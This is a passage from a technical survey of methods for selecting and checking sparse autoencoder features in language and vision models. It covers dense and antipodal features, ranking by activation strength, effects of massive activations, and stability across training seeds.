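If another feature has an encoder cosine of −0.95 with feature $i$ and a decoder cosine of −0.96, the product is 0.91. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, because both cosines would be positive, so the signs need checking. Sun and colleagues found no near-duplicates among the high-scoring features. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense features also scored high in GPT-2 and under both the TopK and JumpReLU variants.

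The pairs arise because activations cannot be negative. A quantity such as position in a sentence varies above and below its typical value, but a single feature can only add its direction, not subtract it. The autoencoder therefore needs one feature for values above the typical level and another for values below it. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop abstract, the two features in a pair never fire together.

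In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out when this split is the best solution for data that vary along a single line and an autoencoder with an L1 penalty. When the penalty is small, the best bias is the median of the data. If a variable is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the median is that minimum, and one feature can represent everything above it. If the variable is active on more than half of the inputs, the median lies inside its range, and the best solution has exactly two features pointing in opposite directions. Dorrell also notes that the pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative activations.

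In this idealized case, each member of a pair fires on at most half of the inputs, although some features in real dictionaries fire on more than 90%. Reading one member of a pair on its own can be unhelpful because it shows only one sign of the underlying quantity. If one feature fires on 40% of tokens and its opposite on 35%, the underlying quantity is active on 75%, and the researcher should study the difference $z_i - z_j$ as one signed variable.

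Opposite directions can also represent two separate variables. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that small artificial models whose true features were known sometimes stored two separate features at opposite ends of one axis. A researcher should therefore read examples from both ends before merging a pair.

### Six kinds of dense feature

Sun and colleagues then looked for the meanings of dense features, mostly in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, and sorted the features into six classes. The table lists the cut-offs they used to count the features in each class.

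| Class | Example | Test and cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Layer 5, feature 4341: starts of sentences | Rank correlation with distance from a text boundary above 0.4 in size |
| Context binding | Layer 12, features 7541 and 2009: two competing topics, which change with the document | More than 75% of changes under steering go the intended way |
| Nullspace | Layer 25, features 13748 and 14325: how uncertain the next-token prediction is | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector in directions that barely affect token scores |
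| Alphabet | Layer 25, feature 15287: next tokens that begin with R | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful words | Layer 2, feature 15089: words that carry content | AUROC above 0.75 for predicting firing from part of speech |
| Principal component | An opposite pair along the direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

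Several of these classes explain why the strongest examples look unrelated. A feature for the start of a paragraph, such as feature 8680 in layer 5, has top examples about many different subjects. Feature 8680 did not respond to extra line breaks that Sun and colleagues inserted into the middle of paragraphs. This suggests that it tracks real paragraph boundaries and not just the newline character.

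The alphabet features concern the next token, so the highlighted token in an example need not contain the letter. In the last layer, Sun and colleagues found 114 of these features. Of these, 21 were dense, making up a fifth of all the dense features in that layer. The single-letter features in their examples fired on 11% of tokens for U and up to 16% for R and T, while a narrower feature for tokens beginning with "br" fired on 0.6%. A 10% ceiling would therefore keep the "br" feature and remove the single-letter features, although they are the same kind of feature.

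The entropy pair shows how a dense feature can affect a model's predictions without favoring any particular token. The model's unembedding matrix turns the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token, but some directions in the vector hardly change those scores. Just before this step, the model rescales the whole vector to a fixed length. Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the part that doesn't is perpendicular to it, with length 4. The total length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1, the part that affects the scores has length 0.6. Without the other part, it would have length 1, and every gap between token scores would be two-thirds larger. A gap of 1.2 between the top two tokens would become 2.0, raising the odds between them from 3.3 to 7.4. The model can therefore lower its confidence by lengthening the part that hardly changes the scores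 directly.

The combined activation of features 13748 and 14325 correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly probability is spread over possible tokens. Removing the direction lowered the entropy, and the effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the rescaling factor fixed, as this explanation predicts. Other features in the same class had hardly any effect on entropy, so belonging to the class does not show that a feature has this role.

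The evidence for context binding is weaker. In one document, the layer 12 pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for its buyer. In another, it seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one member of a pair or the other and used a language model to judge which member's examples the new text resembled. For this pair, the result was inconclusive in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same document and in 71% when they came from other documents. This fits a direction whose meaning depends on the document, but Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the direction represents an abstract property that is the same in every document but hard to describe.

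Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, mostly in one model with one dictionary size. The principal-component class is also a weaker explanation than the others, because it describes a feature's direction but not its meaning. They suspect that some of the unexplained features are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

### Stable subspace, unstable features

The individual dense features are also less dependable than the subspace they span. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the dense subspace recurs when researchers retrain the autoencoder from another random seed, but the individual dense features do not. This is possible because different sets of features can span the same subspace, just as any two axes that are not parallel can describe every point on a sheet of paper. A sparsity penalty normally helps to determine which set the autoencoder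 learns, because the wrong axes require more firings, but it has little effect on that choice when the underlying quantities are active nearly all the time.

A dense feature that fits a label such as "tracks sentence position" in one dictionary may therefore have no exact counterpart in another. Claims about the whole subspace are safer, such as the claim that it contains a direction from which one can read sentence position.

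*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* warns of a more serious problem with features near the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. In models where a few huge activations dominate this direction, the autoencoder rebuilds it from dozens of partly aligned features, and uses a different set for each seed. These features look extremely important because removing one of them badly damages the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run.

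Whether a feature recurs across runs depends on how closely it aligns with the component. Features with a squared cosine of at least 0.6 recurred in every run, but those in the middle range, which starts at 0.01 or 0.03 depending on the model, recurred at most 2.6% of the time. For existing dictionaries, the paper recommends excluding every feature with a squared cosine of 0.01 or more from importance rankings. This removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features that were not dead, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then had a match under another seed.

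A frequency ceiling cannot replace this rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features that reconstruct the first component fire almost exclusively on the start marker, so they are common only if the researcher counts that position. The rule also has the drawback of removing the stable, closely aligned features along with the unstable ones.

### Choosing whether to apply a ceiling

A ceiling on firing frequency is sensible when searching for readable topics. Hardly any subject takes up 10% of the tokens in a general corpus, so the ceiling excludes few topic features and saves time spent on examples with no visible theme. Jedryszek and Crook likewise found almost no clearly readable features in a high-frequency band of their protein dictionary. The ceiling is riskier in a specialized corpus, because a feature for medical language might fire on most tokens in a set of chest X-ray reports. It is better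 to apply the ceiling to frequencies measured on general text.

A ceiling on firing frequency removes some of the features most relevant to a study of how the model works, including those that track position, regulate uncertainty and keep apart the topics of a document. Which features it removes also depends on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, dense features in early layers mostly track position and word type, those in the middle layers respond more to ideas in the text, and those in the last layers mostly control the output. The last two layers also have more of them.

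The 10% ceiling has no special justification. In the first five layers, Sun and colleagues saw short-lived jumps in the number of features firing on more than 5% and more than 10% of inputs, but none in the number firing on more than 20%. They attributed the jumps to variation in autoencoder training. Features between 5% and 20% are therefore borderline, and a researcher should check how the shortlist changes when the ceiling moves within that range.

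### Checking dense features separately

Whatever the aim, dense features belong on a list of their own, where a few inexpensive checks can identify many of them:

1. **Measure what the ceiling removes.** After excluding special tokens, list the features above the ceiling, add up their frequencies and divide by L0. If the result is 50%, a shortlist drawn from the remaining features covers only half of the dictionary's firings.
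2. **Find the pairs.** Compute the antipodality score of each dense feature against the whole dictionary, because the opposite of a feature at 12% might fire on only 8% of tokens. For scores above 0.9, confirm that both cosines are negative and that the two features do not fire together. Then read examples from both ends and, if they describe one quantity, merge the pair into a signed variable.
3. **Flag the first principal component.** Mark features whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with it, and do not treat a large effect on the model's predictions as evidence that these features are meaningful.
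4. **Test for position.** Correlate each direction with the number of tokens since the start of the text, the last newline and the last period. Sun and colleagues used the projection of the activation vector onto the decoder direction, because the feature's own activation is zero over half or more of the range. Newlines and periods tend to occur together, so a feature that correlates with one will often correlate with the other.
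5. **Test for effects on the output.** Multiply the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and look at the 100 most promoted and 100 most suppressed tokens. Next, remove the direction from the activations and measure the change in entropy, with some 50 randomly chosen features for comparison. If the entropy changes much more than it does for those, repeat the test with the rescaling factor fixed.
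6. **Read the rest one document at a time.** A feature that fires independently on 30% of tokens has runs of 1.4 tokens on average. If the observed runs are much longer and position does not explain them, the feature may be tracking a topic within each document. Examples drawn from many documents will hide this, so compare the passages where it fires with the other passages of the same document.

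None of these steps requires labeled data except the test for meaningful words. Sun and colleagues ran that test on a corpus with part-of-speech tags, although an automatic tagger could supply them. Features that fit none of the classes should stay on the list as unexplained. With current methods, these may be more than half of the features that fire this often.

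## Ranking features by activation strength

Setting a minimum and maximum firing frequency can still leave thousands of features in a large dictionary. Many researchers rank these by how strongly they fire to decide which to examine first. Lim, Choi and colleagues give the usual reason in their work on PatchSAE. They treat activation strength as a sign of the autoencoder's confidence and expect features with high values to be more likely to represent a meaningful concept.

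The training loss gives this idea some support. Suppose a feature's decoder direction has length one, and the part of the activation vector that the other features leave unexplained extends a distance $a$ along it. If the feature does not fire, that part adds $a^2$ to the squared error. If it fires with activation $z$ under an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the cost is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ instead. This cost is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, where the saving is

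$$a^2 - \big[(a-z)^2 + \lambda z\big] = z^2.$$

Without a penalty, as in a TopK autoencoder, the loss also falls by $z^2$. A firing at 5 therefore reduces the loss 100 times as much as a firing at 0.5, so strong firings influence training far more than weak ones. But the calculation covers only reconstruction, so a feature that fires strongly on a blend of two concepts, or on the start marker, can reduce the loss as much as one with a clear meaning.

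### Four measures of strength

"Strength" can mean the average over a feature's firings (activation strength), the maximum, the mean of the 50 largest activations, or the overall mean, which is firing frequency times activation strength. These measures can disagree completely. The table shows four hypothetical features in a sample of a million tokens. Apart from the one outlier, their activations follow the exponential model used earlier, in which the maximum is near $\mu_i \ln c_i$ and the mean of the $r$ largest activations is about

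$$T_i(r) \approx \mu_i\left(1 + \ln\frac{c_i}{r}\right).$$

| Feature | Firings | Activation strength | Maximum | Mean of top 50 | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and strong | 200 | 6 | 32 | 14.3 | 0.0012 |
| Fairly common, moderate | 50,000 | 2 | 22 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Dense and weak | 400,000 | 1 | 13 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Weak, with one outlier | 1,000 | 0.6 | 100 | 4.0 | 0.0006 |

Each measure ranks a different feature first. Ranking by activation strength favors features that fire rarely but strongly, because it does not depend on how often a feature fires. It therefore complements a frequency filter, but the ranking must include only features that meet a minimum firing count. Otherwise, features that fired only a few times could rank at the top by luck.

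In the table, a single activation of 100 puts an otherwise weak feature first by maximum. Averaging the top 50 activations reduces the outlier's effect, because it then adds only 2 to the score. However, this average also rises with frequency, and a hundredfold increase in firings adds 4.6 times the feature's activation strength. The average also acts as a mild frequency floor, because a feature with fewer than 50 firings has zeros in the remaining places. A feature that fires ten times scores only a fifth of its activation strength.

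Ranking by overall mean favors frequent features the most. The dense feature is a sixth as strong as the rare feature, but its overall mean is more than 300 times as high.

### Plotting strength against frequency

A scatter plot shows both components at once. Each feature is a point, with the logarithm of its firing frequency on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its activation strength on the vertical axis. Since

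$$\log_{10} m_i = \log_{10} p_i + \log_{10} \mu_i,$$

features with the same overall mean $m_i$ lie on a diagonal line that slopes downwards. A ranking by activation strength starts at the top of the plot and moves straight down, while a ranking by overall mean starts in the top right corner and moves diagonally towards the bottom left.

Hugo Fry made an early plot of this kind in 2024, for autoencoders trained on the image model CLIP. Fry used CLIP's class token, a single vector that summarizes the image, and measured the features on 524,288 images. None of the features was dead, but almost all fell in a band of low activation strength, and the features in this band seemed to fire on images at random. Activation strength separated them from the band of stronger features more clearly than firing frequency did.

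The weak features also had very similar encoder vectors, like the cluster of rare features that Nanda found in a language model. In a smaller dictionary of 16,384 features, the average image activated about 26 features, but Fry found one image that activated 6,458, or 39% of the dictionary. For autoencoders like these, a cut-off at the dip in the histogram of activation strengths could remove the failed features more cleanly than a minimum firing frequency.

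Lim, Choi and colleagues drew the same plot for PatchSAE later that year. They saw a large cluster of rare, weak features at the bottom left, another of frequent, strong features at the top right, and a small one near the center. They found many unreadable features in the bottom left cluster and more readable ones at the top right. One of the readable features they show detects the printed word "MILK". The difference between the clusters is useful evidence for a first filter, but they judged readability from examples and didn't report the share of readable features in each cluster. The two large clusters differ in both frequency and strength, so the plot can't show which of the two matters. Testing strength on its own would require comparing strong and weak features that fire equally often.

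Both plots color each feature by label entropy, which measures how widely its activation spreads over the image classes. If $q_c$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on class $c$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_c q_c \ln q_c.$$

The entropy is zero for a feature that fires on only one class and 6.9 for a feature that spreads evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Calculating it requires class labels, so a label-free study can reproduce the positions of the points but not their colors. The loss of the colors matters less because high-entropy features can still be readable. Lim, Choi and colleagues found some that respond to a style shared by images of many classes. Without labels, a researcher can compare the encoder vectors within each cluster and examine a few dozen randomly chosen features from each.

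Li and colleagues plotted activation strength separately for their vision autoencoder. Most features had a strength between 0.0001 and 0.1, with a small second group near 1. They then looked at features with high activations and presented three readable ones, for trains, violins and toilets. They presented no weak features for comparison, so these examples don't show whether strong features are readable more often than weak ones.

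### Strength rankings in recent vision studies

The top-50 mean and the overall mean are both in current use. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied a classifier that recognizes 70 families of aircraft. The autoencoder had 8,192 features and processed 49 patches from each image. Sharma ranked the features by their mean activation over their top 50 patches, inspected the 100 highest-ranked visually, and then chose eight of them by hand for further tests. Strength was not the only criterion for choosing the eight, because Sharma wanted features for different parts of an aircraft.

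In Sharma's figures for these eight features, the one for windows on commercial airliners ranks first by both top-50 mean and maximum, but the rest of the order changes almost entirely between the two measures. The feature for the fairings under the wing flaps is last by top-50 mean and second by maximum. Across all eight, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.14. Eight hand-picked features are too few for a general estimate, but they show that the two measures are not interchangeable.

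Each of the eight top-ranked features had a dominant theme, but none fired on the same aircraft part in all of its top examples. A landing-gear feature, for example, also fired near the engines. A high rank also did not guarantee that a feature influenced the classifier's predictions, since none of them changed when Sharma switched off each feature across the whole image.

In the study that found no agreement among standard quality measures, Chiaburu and colleagues applied the frequency floor described earlier, then ranked the remaining features by overall mean activation across all images and kept the top 200 of 12,288. The features this rule selects depend heavily on the autoencoder. In their plain ReLU autoencoders, about half of all features were active on each patch, so no feature could fire more than twice as often as the average one. Differences in strength therefore probably determined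 most of the order at the top, and the frequency floor probably removed very little.

The matching pursuit autoencoders, which pick features one at a time, used only 100 features per patch, or 0.8% of the dictionary. A feature in these autoencoders could fire up to about 120 times as often as the average feature, so frequency could easily affect its rank more than strength did. The same ranking rule can therefore favor strong features in one dictionary and common features in another.

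Sharma inspected only the top 100 features, and Chiaburu and colleagues scored only the top 200. Without a random sample from the same dictionary, neither study can show that its ranking found better features than random selection would have. Adding such a sample takes little work. Anyone who reads 100 top-ranked features could also read 50 random ones that pass the same frequency filter, with the two groups mixed so the reader does not know which is which.

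### Strong and weak firings of the same feature

The best evidence that strength matters comes from comparing weak and strong activations of the same feature. Paulo and Belrose divided each feature's activations into deciles by strength and ran their intruder test separately on each decile.

For the version published at ICLR 2026, the researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They picked the intruder 64% of the time on average and 78% of the time in the highest deciles, compared with 20% for guessing. They also ran the test on 1,800 features with the language model Llama 3.1 70B picking the intruder. Its accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest decile than for the weakest, but was well above chance even for the weakest.

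Some features lose readability faster than others as activations weaken. Those with the highest overall scores stayed above 75% in every decile, while the others dropped more sharply. A feature that stays readable at low strength is therefore a better choice to study than one that has equally clear top examples but soon becomes unreadable below them.

These results support reading a feature's strong examples first, but they don't justify ranking features by strength. The deciles are relative to each feature's own range, so an activation of 2 could be in the top decile of one feature and the bottom decile of another. A dictionary's features could each show this pattern even if strong features were no more readable than weak ones. Gerasimov and colleagues did compare features, but on stability rather than readability. They found that stable features more often have very high activation strengths.

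Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature's meaning changes with strength. In this version, all five passages activate the same feature, but four come from one decile and the intruder from another. If the feature simply marked whether one concept was present, its strong and weak examples would look alike, and the judge would be right about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B took this test on 3,700 features:

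| Four passages from | Intruder from | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest decile | Lowest decile | 51% |
| Low deciles | Any other decile | No better than chance |
| Low deciles | High deciles | About 13% |

The judge can often pick out a weak example among strong ones, but it picks out a strong example among weak ones less often than it would by guessing. This is probably because weak examples have little in common, so one of them tends to look odder than the strong one. If strength only measured the degree of a single concept, the test should be about equally hard in both directions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both binary and limited to a single meaning.

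### What the top examples hide

Researchers often describe features from their strongest examples alone. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* gives the language model that writes the explanations the ten sentences with the highest activations, and calls this the standard choice. For a feature that fires 10,000 times, ten examples are 0.1% of its firings.

A feature's strongest activations can all come from one topic even when most of its firings don't. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times on chess, with a mean strength of 5, and 9,000 times on other text, with a mean strength of 1. If both sets of activations are exponentially distributed, about 18 firings exceed a strength of 20, and almost certainly all of them are on chess. Someone who reads the top ten examples will see only chess, although chess accounts for just 10% of the feature's firings and 36% of its total activation.

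Scoring the description on more top examples does not solve the problem. Chiaburu and colleagues take the ten images that activate a feature most, use five to write the description and test it on the other five plus five random images. Random images usually provide little evidence about the feature's weak firings, particularly if the feature is rare. A description that fits only the strongest firings can therefore score highly.

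Descriptions can also be wrong in ways that only unusual text reveals. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested published features of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences they wrote themselves. One feature was automatically described as "references to coffee", but it also fired on "coffin" because it responds to the token "coff". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

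Another feature supposedly detected references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee. It fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. Ronge and colleagues do not establish whether the top examples caused these errors, but they could have, because ordinary text mentions coffee far more often than coffins or cups of poison.

The simplest remedy is to read examples from the whole range. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes how the research group EleutherAI samples from all ten deciles when it generates explanations, so that they cover weak activations as well as strong ones. Two passages per decile make only 20 per feature. It helps to count how many passages fit the description separately for strong and weak activations, because a single average could hide a feature like the chess one.

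*From Activation to Intervention* instead pairs the images that activate a feature most with those that activate it least. A sparse feature has zero activation on nearly every image, so the bottom examples may be an arbitrary selection. Near misses, such as "coffin", "tea" and "cup of poison" for a supposed coffee feature, should reveal more.

### Checking for misleading strength

A feature can also rank high for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Differences in scale are the easiest to correct, using the decoder-length rescaling described earlier. A researcher can check whether scale matters for a particular dictionary by building the shortlist with and without the correction and counting how many features change. Sharma ranked uncorrected activations and used a training method that does not constrain decoder lengths, so the check would be worthwhile there.

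Features should be ranked separately within each layer. Ronge and colleagues examined all the Llama 3.1 features whose descriptions mention coffee and found that activations were larger in deeper layers, so a single ranking across the model would mostly select features from those layers.

Features can't be ranked by maximum activation after they have all been rescaled to the same maximum. This rescaling is common and reasonable for other purposes. Ronge and colleagues divided each feature's activations by its maximum to compare how different coffee features respond to the same words, and Chiaburu and colleagues rescaled activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 before scoring explanations.

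Special tokens are a more serious problem. Ronge and colleagues found features whose activation on the start marker can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary text. Leaving out the marker often solves this, but not always. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing it eliminates extremely large activations in Gemma 2 models but only shrinks them in Gemma 3 models.

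*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar contrast. Removing the first position cut the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Features that help reconstruct this component but are only partly aligned with it can inflate strength rankings. A feature whose decoder direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the component must activate five times as strongly as a perfectly aligned one to contribute the same amount. The parts of these features that lie outside the component can cancel out, so large activations may partly offset one another.

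The first step of the check is to rank the features with and without the first position, and to record the token and position at which each feature peaks. If many top features peak at the same position, the ranking reflects that position and not their meaning. The second step is to measure how much of the remaining variance lies along the first principal component. If that component still dominates, this step also excludes features partly aligned with it, using the squared-cosine cut-off from the discussion of dense features.

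The same problem occurs in image models. In DINOv2, the first principal component accounts for 96% of the variance across patches, and some image models produce extremely large activations on background patches. *From Activation to Intervention* removes features that fire more strongly on backgrounds before evaluating the rest. Without background masks, a researcher can look at the patches where each feature fires most strongly and be suspicious of features that peak on blank sky or walls.

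Dense features mainly distort the overall mean. Ronge and colleagues list several in Llama 3.1 that fire on more than 90% of tokens, including one described as being about climate change that fires on 96.67%. Such a feature can outrank nearly every sparse feature even if it activates weakly. Printing frequency and activation strength next to each overall mean shows which features on the shortlist exceed the frequency ceiling. If many do, it is better to rank by activation strength within bands of similar frequency, such as 0.01% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 1%.

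Duplicated text especially inflates the top-50 mean. If a corpus contains 50 copies of one page, a feature that fires strongly on one sentence of that page can have that sentence as all 50 of its top examples, which makes its top-50 mean equal to its maximum. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating feature explanations, removes passages that are identical apart from capitalization and spacing, and keeps up to 12 distinct examples per feature. This misses near-copies, such as two versions of a page with different dates. Comparing passages by their overlapping word sequences would catch most of those.

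In image models, patches from one picture can have the same effect as duplicated text. Sharma's study used 49 patches per image, so a feature's top 50 patches could come from just two images. Keeping only the strongest patch from each image before averaging prevents this.

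## Using stability and token variety as further signals

Stability and token variety provide information that firing frequency and activation strength do not. Stability measures whether a feature found in one trained dictionary reappears when researchers train the autoencoder again. Token variety is the range of tokens on which a feature fires, which shows whether it responds to more than one particular word. Researchers can measure both without labels, but a strict cut-off on either can discard some of the most informative features.

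### Measuring stability across random seeds

To measure stability, a researcher trains several autoencoders on the same activations with the same settings and changes only the random seed. Two features from different dictionaries count as the same if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With $N$ further dictionaries, the reappearance rate of feature $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j\, \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big],$$

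where $d_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$ in dictionary $k$. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, which sounds lenient but is far beyond chance. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

With their 96 dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues could check whether each feature reappeared in the other 95. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. With 64 features active per token, 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and relatively few reappeared at rates near the middle.

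Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a stricter rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They pair the features of two dictionaries one to one, and count a feature as shared only if its encoder vector and decoder direction both match the same partner with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. Under this rule, two runs on the language model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and about 35% of features appeared in only one of nine runs.

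Few researchers can train dozens of dictionaries. Lim and colleagues trained three. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in both of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in neither, and they left the rest unlabeled. These labels are noisier than labels based on dozens of dictionaries, since a feature with a true reappearance rate of 50% has a one in four chance of being labeled stable. Few features have rates near 50%, so the error matters less than it otherwise would.

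A feature's stability also depends on how the researcher trained the dictionary. At a similar L0 on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found 9.8% of features unstable with TopK, 3.4% with JumpReLU and 0.3% with a plain ReLU and an L1 penalty. However, the ReLU autoencoder explained less of the variance (83%, against 89% for TopK). Longer training reduced instability up to a point, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

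Too little training is a much bigger problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2% of features had a close match in the reference. After 50 million, 29% did, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. If most features in a dictionary fail to reappear, the first thing to check is whether the autoencoder needs more training.

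Features from different seeds can have similar decoder directions but different effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared the change in an image model's output from removing a feature with the change from separately removing its best match in another seed's dictionary. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. Depending on the model and layer, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. In one layer of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7.

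The reason is partly geometric. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall activation sizes. At the layer where the features sit, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho \;\ge\; 1 - c^2\rho^2.$$

With $c = 0.7$, this is at least 0.51, even if the two features always fire together. Getting it down to 0.25 requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.87. When Li fitted cosine thresholds to predict which pairs would pass, the best decoder threshold was 0.96. The 0.7 rule is therefore adequate for finding features that probably represent the same thing, but not for assuming that intervening on one will have the same effect as intervening on the other.

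### What unstable features have in common

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones. In the dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, the mean firing frequency was 0.18% for unstable features and 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features also matter less to the autoencoder and the language model. The researchers masked $N$ randomly chosen stable features by setting their activations to zero, then did the same with $4N$ unstable ones, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency ($4 \times 0.18\% = 0.72\%$). Masking the unstable features barely changed the share of variance explained and only modestly worsened the model's next-token predictions. Masking the stable features did considerably more damage to both.

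The experiment controls for firing frequency but not for activation strength. Stable features more often have very high activations, and the reconstruction loss depends on the square of the activation, so some of the difference may reflect stronger firing.

Explanations of stable and unstable features also differ. Among features whose explanations predicted their firing well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature fires on words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable.

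The geometry of unstable features suggests that they are not noise. The unstable features of one dictionary span a lower-dimensional subspace than the stable ones do, and the main directions of that subspace describe the unstable features of other dictionaries almost as well as those of the original dictionary. The subspace therefore stays largely the same across seeds even though the individual features change. Dense features behave similarly, as described earlier.

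Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data. They built a true dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The experiment shows that crowding many concepts into few dimensions is enough to cause instability but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that crowding explains every unstable feature in a real model.

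Checking stability also reveals a problem that interpretability scores don't detect. In autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automated explanations of the remaining features could still score highly. A well-explained feature is therefore better evidence about the trained model if it is also stable.

Anyone who already has several dictionaries can combine their features into a new one instead of filtering. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a dictionary from the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After a short tuning run on about 2 million tokens, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and its average interpretability score was slightly higher (0.850 against 0.818).

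### Does frequency predict stability?

If common features were reliably the stable ones, a frequency filter would make the extra training runs unnecessary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, come close to claiming this. They matched features across independently trained TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M and grouped them by frequency:

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine with match | Spread |
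|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

Average stability across seeds rises steadily from the rarest features to the most common. Song and colleagues explain the trend using artificial data in which, as in natural text, a few concepts are common and most are rare. When the dictionary is too small for all the concepts, the common ones get a disproportionate share of the features. In one experiment, a group of concepts twice as frequent as another received about 2.6 times as many features. The autoencoder can then learn the common concepts accurately under every seed, while the rare ones have to share features in ways that vary between seeds.

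The trend is real but is of little use for predicting the similarity of any single feature. The first and last rows, which make the trend look steep, contain only 1% of the features. If the spreads are standard deviations, the frequency groups account for only about 6% of the variation in similarity, and the rest is variation among features that fire about equally often.

Paulo and Belrose found an even less consistent relationship between firing frequency and stability across seeds. The most frequent features in their Pythia-160M dictionary reappeared under all eight other seeds and the rarest under none, but between those extremes, many features with no match under any other seed fired more often than features with a match under all eight.

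Lim and colleagues tested frequency directly as a predictor and got the weak results reported earlier, an AUROC of 0.610 on Pythia-70m and 0.494 on GPT-2 small. They excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, which would rule out the table's first two rows. This partly explains why their results differ from those of Song and colleagues, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the cutoff removed under 3% of the Pythia-70m dictionary.

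These results are also compatible with the averages of 0.44% and 0.18%. If the logarithms of the frequencies in each group are normally distributed, with a standard deviation that corresponds to a factor of five, a 2.4-fold difference between the groups gives an AUROC of about 0.65. The AUROC could be lower if a few very common features raise the stable group's average. A frequency floor is a sensible way to remove the least stable tail, but above the floor, choosing more frequent features does little to improve stability.

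### Predicting stability from one training run

Frequency does poorly, but other statistics from a single run do much better. Lim and colleagues computed six for each feature and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the feature was stable. The best single predictor was neighbor crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary:

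$$C_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } 10} \cos(d_i, d_j).$$

The table gives the AUROC for each statistic alone on Pythia-70m, and how much the combined predictor loses without it.

| Statistic | Alone | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution: rise in error when the feature is switched off, averaged over its firings | 0.802 | 0.002 |
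| Activation strength | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |
| All six together | 0.869 | |

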